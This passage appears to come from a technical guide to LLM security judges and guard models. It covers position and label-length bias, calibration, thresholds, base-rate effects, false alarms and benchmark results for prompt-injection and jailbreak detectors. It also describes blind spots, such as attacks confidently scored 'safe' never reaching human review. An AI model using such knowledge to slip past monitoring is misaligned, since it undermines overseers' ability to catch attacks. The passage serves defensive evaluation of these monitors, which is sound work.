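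Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared accuracy across the four positions. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points.

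Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, but left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with that instruction. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to the effect, based on tests of DeepSeek models. They always put option A first, so their results can't distinguish a preference for the letter from one for the position. Their questions tested general knowledge and had four options, so a security judge with two labels may behave differently.

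A preference may not show up in an easy test. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A judge that gets nearly every test message right might therefore show no bias until it has to classify harder messages in use.

The standard correction is to ask the question with the options in each position and average the results. Suppose a prompt lists "A. safe, B. unsafe", and the judge gives A a probability of 0.60. With the labels swapped, so that A means "unsafe", it gives A 0.70. The judge has chosen A both times, so its two verdicts contradict each other. The average for "safe" is (0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 2, or 0.45, and the average for "unsafe" is 0.55, so the corrected verdict is "unsafe". With two labels, this doubles the number of model calls. If the provider returns only text, the program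 can't average probabilities, but it can send messages with contradictory verdicts to a human.

PriDe, a method that needs less computation, estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small sample and removes it from later answers. *SCOPE* (2025) gives the sample size as 5% of the data. If the estimated preference is 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, the program can divide each new probability by the estimate for that letter. For the first ordering above, 0.60 ÷ 0.65 is about 0.92 and 0.40 ÷ 0.35 is about 1.14, so the verdict is again "unsafe". Researchers sometimes describe this as subtracting the model's prior preference, because dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms.

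Using "safe" and "unsafe" as labels avoids the letters, which can also reduce accuracy, but the order of the two words in the prompt may still matter.

### Label length and prior preference

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) explain in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that the length adjustment described earlier can overcorrect for the advantage of short labels. Once a model has produced the start of a long label, the remaining tokens are often easy to predict, and their high probabilities raise the label's average.

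Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.40 to "benign", which is a single token. It assigns 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 to the three tokens of "indirect prompt injection", for a product of about 0.086. Without a length adjustment, the verdict is "benign". The adjustment takes the cube root of 0.086, which is about 0.44, so the verdict becomes "indirect prompt injection" even though that label's first token had a probability of only 0.10.

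Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct this by also measuring how much the model favours each label when there is nothing to classify. They replace the input with text such as "N/A" or an empty string, written *x*₀ here, and compute:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid x_0)^{1/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in label *y*. In practice, the bottom term is an average over five such inputs. If the adjusted probabilities for an empty message are 0.30 for "benign" and 0.50 for "indirect prompt injection", the scores are 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 and 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88, so "benign" again has the higher score.

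With five examples in the prompt, this method raised the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B across eight datasets from 54.2% to 63.5%. The gain was largest, from 41.0% to 67.7%, on a set of newsgroup posts with 20 labels. On a set of news articles with only four labels, the score fell from 83.8% to 78.0%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the correction was unnecessary there because the prompt already contained an example of every label. They tested no security tasks, and most of their models had 6 to 8 billion parameters.

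The method is based on a 2021 technique that assumes a model should have no preference among labels when the input is empty. This is also a problem for security judges, because an empty message is harmless and a good judge should strongly prefer "safe". Suppose a judge with two single-token labels gives "safe" 0.95 and "unsafe" 0.05 for an empty message, then 0.90 and 0.10 for a real one. Dividing the second pair by the first gives scores of about 0.95 for "safe" and 2.0 for "unsafe", so the program blocks a message that the judge gave a 90% probability of being safe. A developer could instead estimate the preference from a balanced set of real harmless and dangerous messages, and check the corrected verdicts on a separate set.

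### Guard models that reason

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy and the content to classify, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. It comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with conventional classifiers, which infer the policy from labelled examples instead of reading it. A developer can therefore change gpt-oss-safeguard's rules without retraining it.

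OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a test in which the model applied several policies to each item and scored a point only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from. The strict marking partly explains these low scores. A judge that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, both versions had an F1 of about 0.80, compared with about 0.76 for the original models. The original models also reason, so these comparisons measure the effect of the additional training, not of reasoning.

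NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B has a switch that turns reasoning on or off. The research behind it, *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same safety data, with and without reasoning traces. The dual-mode version learned to answer with or without reasoning. The table gives average F1 scores on standard safety tests and on custom policies, such as a ban on financial advice.

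| Version | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Trained and run with full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Trained and run with one sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, the dual-mode version did equally well with reasoning on or off. Learning from reasoning traces seems to have helped even with reasoning off. Reasoning helped more with custom policies, and Sreedhar and colleagues suggest turning it on only when the policy differs from the one used in training.

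Without reasoning, the average time per item was 0.019 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors. One sentence of reasoning raised it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds, and full reasoning raised it by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds. Because the hardware processed many items at once, a user with a single message could wait longer than these averages.

Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in English, took all their reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and did not thoroughly check whether the reasoning was correct. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as policy language that differs from the developer's. A trace can help a developer find an ambiguous rule, but the verdict may be wrong even when the trace is persuasive.

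OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model can be too slow and costly to run on all content. For some risks, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses a reasoning model only on the content they select. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

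In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, models did slightly better on average when asked to explain before giving a verdict rather than after, and the difference was larger in smaller models. But having the same model review its verdict in a second call made nearly every combination of model and prompt less accurate.

### Repeated runs and model versions

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero amounts to greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the more probable label, however small its lead. This makes verdicts more repeatable, but it can't correct a preference for the wrong label. Suppose a judge gives "safe" a probability of 0.55 and "unsafe" 0.45 for each of 1,000 similar attacks. Sampling from those probabilities would catch about 450 attacks, while temperature zero would catch none. If the probabilities were reversed, sampling would catch about 550 and temperature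 zero would catch all 1,000.

Weng and colleagues describe a judge that made the same error in all three runs at temperature zero. It labelled an agent's behaviour "unsafe" even though the agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The verdict changed to "safe" only when the researchers moved an exception unrelated to the case.

Every combination of model and prompt in Biskupski and Kleber's final group had at least 95.54% agreement across five runs at temperature zero. The small Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate. In Weng and colleagues' tests, the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini, so one run can be too few to compare two prompts reliably. If a new prompt changes 5% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, ordinary variation between runs could explain the whole difference.

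Individual verdicts can also change between runs even when the average score is stable. NVIDIA's sample configuration for its Nemotron reasoning model sets the temperature to 0.6, as Sreedhar and colleagues did in their tests. Their F1 scores on standard tests typically varied by less than 0.005 over four runs. But when they ran a reasoning guard model four times on each of its training examples, it was right all four times on only 85% of them. An operator could find doubtful cases by sampling several verdicts for each input and sending split decisions to a human, though this requires extra model calls.

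Changing the model can alter far more verdicts than rerunning it. In Weng and colleagues' tests, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of identical items. When the policy was rephrased, the items whose verdicts changed also differed mostly from model to model, so wording that works with one model may not suit its replacement. Weng and colleagues did not compare successive versions of the same model, but a provider's update could have similar effects. A developer can reduce this risk by specifying a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and by rerunning a labelled set of messages on any new version before switching to it.

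## Confidence scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A judge returns the same label whether it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A program that also receives a confidence score could, for example, block the message scored 0.99 and ask a human about the one scored 0.51. This works only if right verdicts tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Even when they do, the scores are easy to misread if attacks are rare.

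### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the judge to include one with its label, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very confident" that the program converts to a number. A developer can also run the judge several times with some randomness and count the votes, so that eight "unsafe" replies out of ten mean 80% confidence. A third method is to put the judge's verdict into a follow-up prompt, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". The fourth is to read the probabilities of the labels themselves, as in whole-label scoring.

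Stated confidence and repeated sampling work with any model because they use only the text it generates. The other two methods need token probabilities, which some paid services do not return. For this reason, *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) could not measure the calibration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

Cook and Song compared all four methods in a study published in November 2026. The eleven models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The five datasets contained customers' questions to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, newsgroup posts, film reviews and factual claims. Each had between 3 and 151 labels, and none was about security. The table gives averages over nine of the models.

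| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free reply, treated as 100% confident) | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated on a five-step scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Follow-up question | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Whole-label probabilities, constrained | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
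| Probabilities of one-token codes, constrained | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, not dangerous messages from harmless ones. Constraining the reply barely changed accuracy, so the method mattered mainly for the confidence scores. Methods based on token probabilities had AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for sampling and stated confidence. Models that stated their confidence did slightly better when they gave the label first.

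Sampling did worst, probably because the ten replies rarely differed. Its ECE of 0.254 was close to the 0.276 that a judge would get if its confidence were always 100%. For Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, sampling had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

One-token codes, such as letters, let the model answer in a single step. They lowered accuracy by about 6 points with plain replies and 3 points with JSON, but barely changed the AUROC. The drop depended heavily on the model. With plain replies, it was less than 1 point for Gemma 4 31B and about 9 points for the small Gemma 4 E2B.

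Qwen 3.5 9B had the best AUROC of any single model, at 0.802. With a different scoring rule, its AUROC was 0.793 and its ECE was only 0.053. Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for every label, had an AUROC of 0.801 and an ECE of 0.086. Its maker has not published its training data, which may include the test sets. The same is true of the open models.

Cook and Song used a single English prompt for each method and dataset, so different wording might change the ranking of methods with similar scores. Their averages leave out the two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which were much less accurate. The smaller model was right on 24.5% of inputs with free replies and 22.0% with constrained ones. On the bank questions, the constraint corrected 1.7% of its answers but turned 11.6% from right to wrong. One likely reason is that the parser could find the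 right label inside a longer reply, whereas the mask made the model start with a label.

### Calibration of guard models

Most guard models can provide a confidence score from the probabilities of their two labels. The software renormalises these probabilities, which can itself cause overconfidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Even the best average ECEs were poor, at 0.144 for prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for replies (MD-Judge). On one set of prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts more than 90% confidence, and too many of those verdicts were wrong.

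On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349. That F1 means at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can explain at most about 0.13 of the ECE. If both figures cover the same verdicts, the rest of the error came from underconfidence, where verdicts were right more often than their scores implied. An operator who sent WildGuard's low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would have given them many attacks the model had already labelled correctly.

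Liu and colleagues also gave guard models a user's prompt with a blank reply and asked them to judge the reply. A blank reply is harmless whatever the prompt. But Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones, so its score for the reply partly reflected the prompt.

Newer guard models can be well calibrated on familiar kinds of input. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues reported that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09 on eight standard tests of prompts and replies. The table shows results on less familiar inputs. The first column covers records of an AI agent's actions, and the other two cover tests in which the judge must apply a policy it receives with the input. Each cell gives F1, then ECE.

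| Guard model | Agent records | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.07 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.10 / 0.49 | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 0.07 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.08 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.06 |

PolicyGuard, a model for detecting policy violations, had fairly accurate scores on both policy tests but not on agent records. A developer who checks a model's calibration on chat prompts therefore learns little about its calibration on an agent's actions.

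Pham and colleagues built UniGuard by further training the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. During training, they compared the model's confidence on a case in one format with the probability it gave to the right label in the others, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence. The additional formats were synthetic, and they do not claim that the results extend to new kinds of harm or new tools.

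### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct confidence scores without retraining the model. It divides every label's logit *z* by the same positive number *T* before applying softmax:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a logit of 3 and "safe" a logit of 1. With *T* = 1, the probability of "unsafe" is about 88%. With *T* = 2, the logits become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to about 73%. Values of *T* below 1 push probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The developer chooses the value of *T* that gives the correct labels the highest overall likelihood on a set of labelled examples.

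Temperature scaling does not change which label is most probable, so it cannot correct a wrong verdict. With two labels, it also keeps the scores in the same order. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any adjustment that always maps a higher score to a higher score leaves AUROC unchanged, so a judge that ranks its verdicts badly will still do so after such calibration.

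The labelled examples also have to resemble live traffic. Suppose a judge assigns 95% confidence to a group of test messages but is right on only 80% of them. Temperature scaling can lower that score to 80%. If the judge is right on only 60% of the live messages it scores at 95%, the adjusted score will still be 80%. Nobody can detect this error from the live scores alone, because the judge's original score is 95% in both cases.

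Afrin and Shihab prove this limit. Suppose two sources have identical messages and scores, but 25% of the verdicts are right for one and 75% for the other. Without labels, any method must report the same confidence for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Avoiding this requires either labels from the new source or an assumption about how it differs from the old one.

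Temperature scaling gave mixed results when real models were tested on different data. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on one small dataset and applied it to the others. For replies, this reduced Llama Guard's average ECE from 0.227 to 0.194 but raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145. When Pham and colleagues used temperature scaling instead of their own training penalty, the average ECE on the three unfamiliar tests was 0.185, compared with 0.079 with the penalty and about 0.30 with neither.

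Image classifiers have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, reports that temperature scaling did not reduce ECE on images with heavy simulated cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after), because the temperature was fitted on clear images. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on one collection of chest X-rays made models more confident in their wrong answers on another.

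A few labels from the new source can help. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open models judge answers to eight kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, and state the probability that each was correct. A temperature fitted on one task gave worse probabilities than the raw scores in 13% of transfers to another task. With 16 labelled examples from the new task, this fell to 9%, though the average ECE was still 0.254, down from 0.393. Platt scaling, a more flexible correction with two adjustable numbers, made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers when fitted on the old task.

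For a security judge, 16 random live messages would probably contain no attacks at all. The developer has to collect attacks separately, and the labelled set then contains a much larger share of attacks than live traffic does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a correction for such a change, which shifts the logarithm of the odds. If π is the share of attacks in the labelled set and π′ is their share in live traffic, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies:

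$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose half of the labelled messages are attacks, and the judge gives a message a well-calibrated 95% probability of being hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one live message in 10,000 is hostile, the formula multiplies these odds by 1/9,999, which lowers the probability to about 0.19%.

The correction assumes that only the mix of attacks and harmless messages has changed, and that each kind still gets the same range of scores as before. That is often false when a judge moves to a new task. Afrin and Shihab tested a version that estimates the new mix from unlabelled scores, and it gave worse probabilities than the raw scores in 49% of transfers.

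### Rare attacks and false alarms

The same arithmetic determines how many flagged messages are real attacks. Let π be the base rate (the share of inputs that are hostile), *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks make up π*t* of all inputs, and flagged harmless messages make up (1 − π)*f*. Precision is the first quantity divided by the total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

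Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are hostile, and its judge detects 95 of the hostile ones. The table shows how precision depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Catching the other five attacks would hardly help. With a 1% false-positive rate and perfect detection, precision would still be just under 1%.

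Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits such a system's performance. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. In a later journal version, Axelsson (2000) illustrated it with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

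Published precision figures can hide this effect because test sets usually contain many attacks. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. They report 99.6% precision, a 95.4% true-positive rate and a 1.0% false-positive rate. Judging by another of their figures, about 73% of the samples were attacks. If one input in 10,000 were hostile, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.9%.

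How serious low precision is depends on what the program does with flagged messages. If it refuses them, a 1% false-positive rate means it refuses one harmless request in 100, which some services could accept. If it sends them to an analyst who spends two minutes reading each one, the 10,000 false alarms take about 330 hours. Frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system, according to a University of Texas at Austin lecture on intrusion detection.

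Acting on every alarm is therefore expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to address this problem. Waiting may help because further alarms about the same user add evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is hostile, and the judge flags 95% of hostile users' messages and 1% of other users' messages. Each flag multiplies the odds that a user is hostile by 95. The probability is about 1% after one flagged message and about 47% after two in a row. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they may not be, since a student of computer security could trigger the same false alarm every day.

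### Choosing a threshold

With two labels and greedy decoding, a judge in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. An operator who needs fewer false alarms can set a higher threshold, but only if the program receives a score. The documented NeMo self-check returns True or False, so the operator cannot adjust the threshold.

To limit false alarms to 0.1%, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 10,000 harmless messages from the application, check their labels and score them with the judge.
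2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score and flag only messages that score above it, so that there are at most ten false alarms.
4. Apply this threshold to a set of labelled attacks to find the true-positive rate.
5. Confirm both rates on messages that played no part in choosing the threshold.

A small sample cannot confirm a very low false-positive rate. A judge with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on 1,000 harmless messages. In a service with a million harmless messages, the same judge would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

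Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold. Suppose a judge writes its confidence as one of five levels and labels 2% of harmless messages "unsafe" at the highest level. Any threshold that flags anything will then have a false-positive rate of at least 2%. Token probabilities have many more possible values, so they usually allow finer control.

With a threshold of 0.5, Goehausen and Sousa's detector caught 98.9% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. When they limited the false-positive rate to 1%, it caught 95.4%. On one million inputs containing 100 attacks, the stricter setting would miss three or four more attacks but raise about 32,000 fewer false alarms.

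In five rounds of training on different parts of the data, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 on the held-out data stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. That range covers almost half of the scale, though Goehausen and Sousa describe the thresholds as tightly clustered. A developer who retrains a detector should therefore choose its threshold again.

A threshold that works for one source of text may also fail on another. The 1% limit in this evaluation applied to all the datasets combined. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts for testing over-blocking, the same threshold produced false alarms on 2.7% of prompts. On BIPIA, a set of 125 samples for testing detection of indirect prompt injection, the shared threshold gave an F1 of 80.2%. A threshold chosen for BIPIA alone gave 91.9% with no false alarms, though this result is somewhat optimistic because Goehausen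 and Sousa chose the threshold on the same samples they scored. A company that screens both chat messages and emails should still measure the false-positive rate separately for each, and may need two thresholds.

Recalibrating a judge changes the meaning of any threshold already in use. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the program accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.5 and abstained otherwise. Recalibrating the scores with Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many of them below 0.5, which cut the share of accepted verdicts from 74% to 37%. Although the new probabilities were more accurate on average, the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining.

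### Sending uncertain cases to people

An operator can also use two thresholds. The program blocks messages that score above the upper one, passes those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human. The table gives invented results for the service with one million inputs and 100 attacks.

| Score for "unsafe" | Attacks | Harmless messages | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.98 | 70 | 100 | Block |
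| 0.60 to 0.98 | 25 | 9,899 | Human review |
| Below 0.60 | 5 | 989,901 | Pass |

A single threshold at 0.60 would catch the same 95 attacks but block about 10,000 harmless messages. With two thresholds, the program blocks only 100 harmless messages automatically. If the reviewers recognise 20 of the 25 attacks in their queue, the system stops 90 attacks in total.

The reviewers would have to read 9,924 messages to find those attacks, or about 400 for each one. If they have time for only 1,000, the operator can raise the lower threshold until only the 1,000 highest-scoring messages remain in the band. Any attacks with lower scores will then pass. When attacks are rare, the lower threshold may therefore depend more on staff time than on the judge's uncertainty. The band does not need to be centred on 0.5, since most messages with a score of 0.9 may still be harmless.

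Better calibration can reduce the number of inputs sent for review. Pham and colleagues tested a rule under which UniGuard handled the inputs it was confident about and deferred the rest for review. UniGuard handled between 73% and 78% of inputs on the three unfamiliar tests, while a version without their calibration penalty handled 34% to 42%.

The second reviewer can also be another program. Goehausen and Sousa's detector settles about 90% of requests in its first stage and sends the rest for further analysis. Half of all requests take 53 milliseconds or less, but the slowest 5% take more than 570. An operator could shorten the queue for human review this way if the second program does not make the same mistakes as the first.

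Neither arrangement catches an attack that the judge confidently labels "safe", because the message never enters the queue. Random checks of passed messages are unlikely to find one either. In the invented example, five attacks are among nearly 990,000 passed messages, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of including one. The operator can get a better estimate of the miss rate by regularly sending known attacks through the system and counting how many pass.

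## Measured accuracy in screening prompts and model replies

A chatbot's judge can screen a prompt before the chatbot answers it and can also decide whether the answer is harmful. The correct verdicts can differ within one exchange. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and the chatbot refuses, the judge should label the prompt unsafe and the reply safe.

A model that is better than another at screening requests may be worse at checking outputs. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research assistant that checks both the user's request and its own finished output. Running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the assistant missed fewer unsafe requests than it did on GPT-4o (36% versus 45%) but more unsafe outputs (57% versus 41%). Both versions wrongly flagged 8% of harmless requests and 4% of harmless outputs.

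In *TRACE*, 14 of 18 guard models scored highest on prompts, lower on final replies and lowest on the reasoning traces that models write before replying. The largest Qwen3Guard, for example, had an F1 of 88.4% on prompts and 83.6% on replies. Part of the gap between prompts and replies comes from the mix of examples. About 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 45% of the replies, so a judge that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 73% on prompts and 62% on replies. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5% on prompts, which is lower than flagging every prompt would score.

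*TRACE* takes its labels from a vote among three language models. People labelled only the cases where no model in the majority could quote its evidence exactly, so the scores mainly measure agreement with other models. The safe and unsafe prompts also came from different collections, so a guard model might tell them apart partly by style.

### Prompt screening on public and new test sets

Measured accuracy can depend more on the test set than on the model. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports results for Llama Guard 3 8B on six sets of prompts. Its F1 was 98.9% on HarmBench and 99.5% on SimpleSafetyTests, but these sets contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms cannot lower the score. On the other four sets it scored between 53.1% and 79.7%, with the lowest score on ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot. Correcting mistakes in the test labels changed no score by more than 2.5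 points, so labeling errors explain little of the spread.

Public test sets may also overstate the accuracy of guard models that have seen similar prompts in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The table shows the accuracy of five models on each set and the share of all harmless prompts that each model labelled correctly.

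| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |

Some of these drops come from the different mix of prompts. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones. A model that rarely flags anything will score lower on the new set even if it detects attacks equally well in both. This seems to explain the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts across both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop, however, reflects worse detection. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones. These rates are approximate because some of the paper's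 totals don't match each other.

Young recommends choosing guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B does best by that measure, losing 6.5 points. But it misclassified more than a third of the harmless prompts, as did Llama Guard 3 1B, the other model with a small loss. A judge that flagged everything would score 93% on the new prompts, so an operator also needs to know the false-positive rate.

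The new prompts are weak evidence about any particular model. Young wrote them, the set is so small that the margin of error is 8.2 points, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, Young presents "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as hard to detect, but many companies would want their chatbot to answer it. Young also acknowledges being unable to tell from the results whether Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training or was less able to handle unfamiliar ones.

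Two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its replies and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. A mask that allowed only the labels would have prevented these answers.

### Prompted judges and small trained models

A small guard model can match a much larger one on familiar kinds of prompt. In *TRACE*, two models with 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, had F1 scores of 85.5% and 88.2% on prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 20 billion parameters, scored 87.0%. In Young's tests, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma (62.4%) was more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version (54.7%).

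Prompted judges are not consistently better or worse than these models. On the Singapore government's test messages, a prompted Gemini model caught many more attacks than the smallest Qwen3Guard. In the research assistant, however, general-purpose models missed more than a third of unsafe requests. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the assistant's guard raised the share of attacks stopped from 53.6% to 62.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 3.7% to 5.9%.

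The test sets differ too much for a developer to combine these results into a single ranking. A fairer comparison would run both kinds of judge on the same prompts from the application and set their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. Many published comparisons use one threshold instead. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, uses 0.5 for every model and dataset because developers often do not know what share of inputs will be dangerous in deployment.

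### Harmless text that looks suspicious

A judge that relies on particular words will flag harmless prompts that contain them. NotInject, the test set introduced earlier, measures this error in prompt-injection detectors. According to *InjecGuard* (2024), its developers built it in three steps:

1. They compared known injection attacks with ordinary user messages and listed the words that were much more frequent in the attacks.
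2. They removed words that did not really indicate an attack.
3. They used language models to write harmless sentences containing the remaining words.

The word "ignore" is common in prompt injections but also appears in harmless questions such as "Can I ignore this warning light until Monday?" A detector that flags this question has probably learned to detect the word rather than the intent. Goehausen and Sousa's detector, for example, raised more false alarms on NotInject than on their test sets as a whole.

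A judge can have a high error rate on such a set and a much lower one in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless messages contain suspicious words, and the judge flags 20% of those messages and 0.5% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.7%. But the messages with suspicious words cause almost 30% of the false alarms, and many of those messages may come from the same few people, such as the company's security staff.

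Training can reduce this dependence on words. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a detector that reads a language model's internal activity while the model writes. Its training data include pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar vocabulary, to discourage the detector from relying on individual words.

Current guard models still raise many false alarms on public safety tests. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, compares its developers' guard models with four public ones. The developers' 4-billion-parameter model flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 in English was 13 to 15 points lower than that of the developers' model. The developers have an interest in the result, so independent researchers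 would need to repeat the comparison before an operator relied on the ranking.

### False alarms in deployed systems

Figures from live services are harder to interpret. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic has acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct detections and counts sessions rather than messages, so it is not a false-positive rate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors were independent, about 5% of sessions of ten harmless messages would contain a false alarm.

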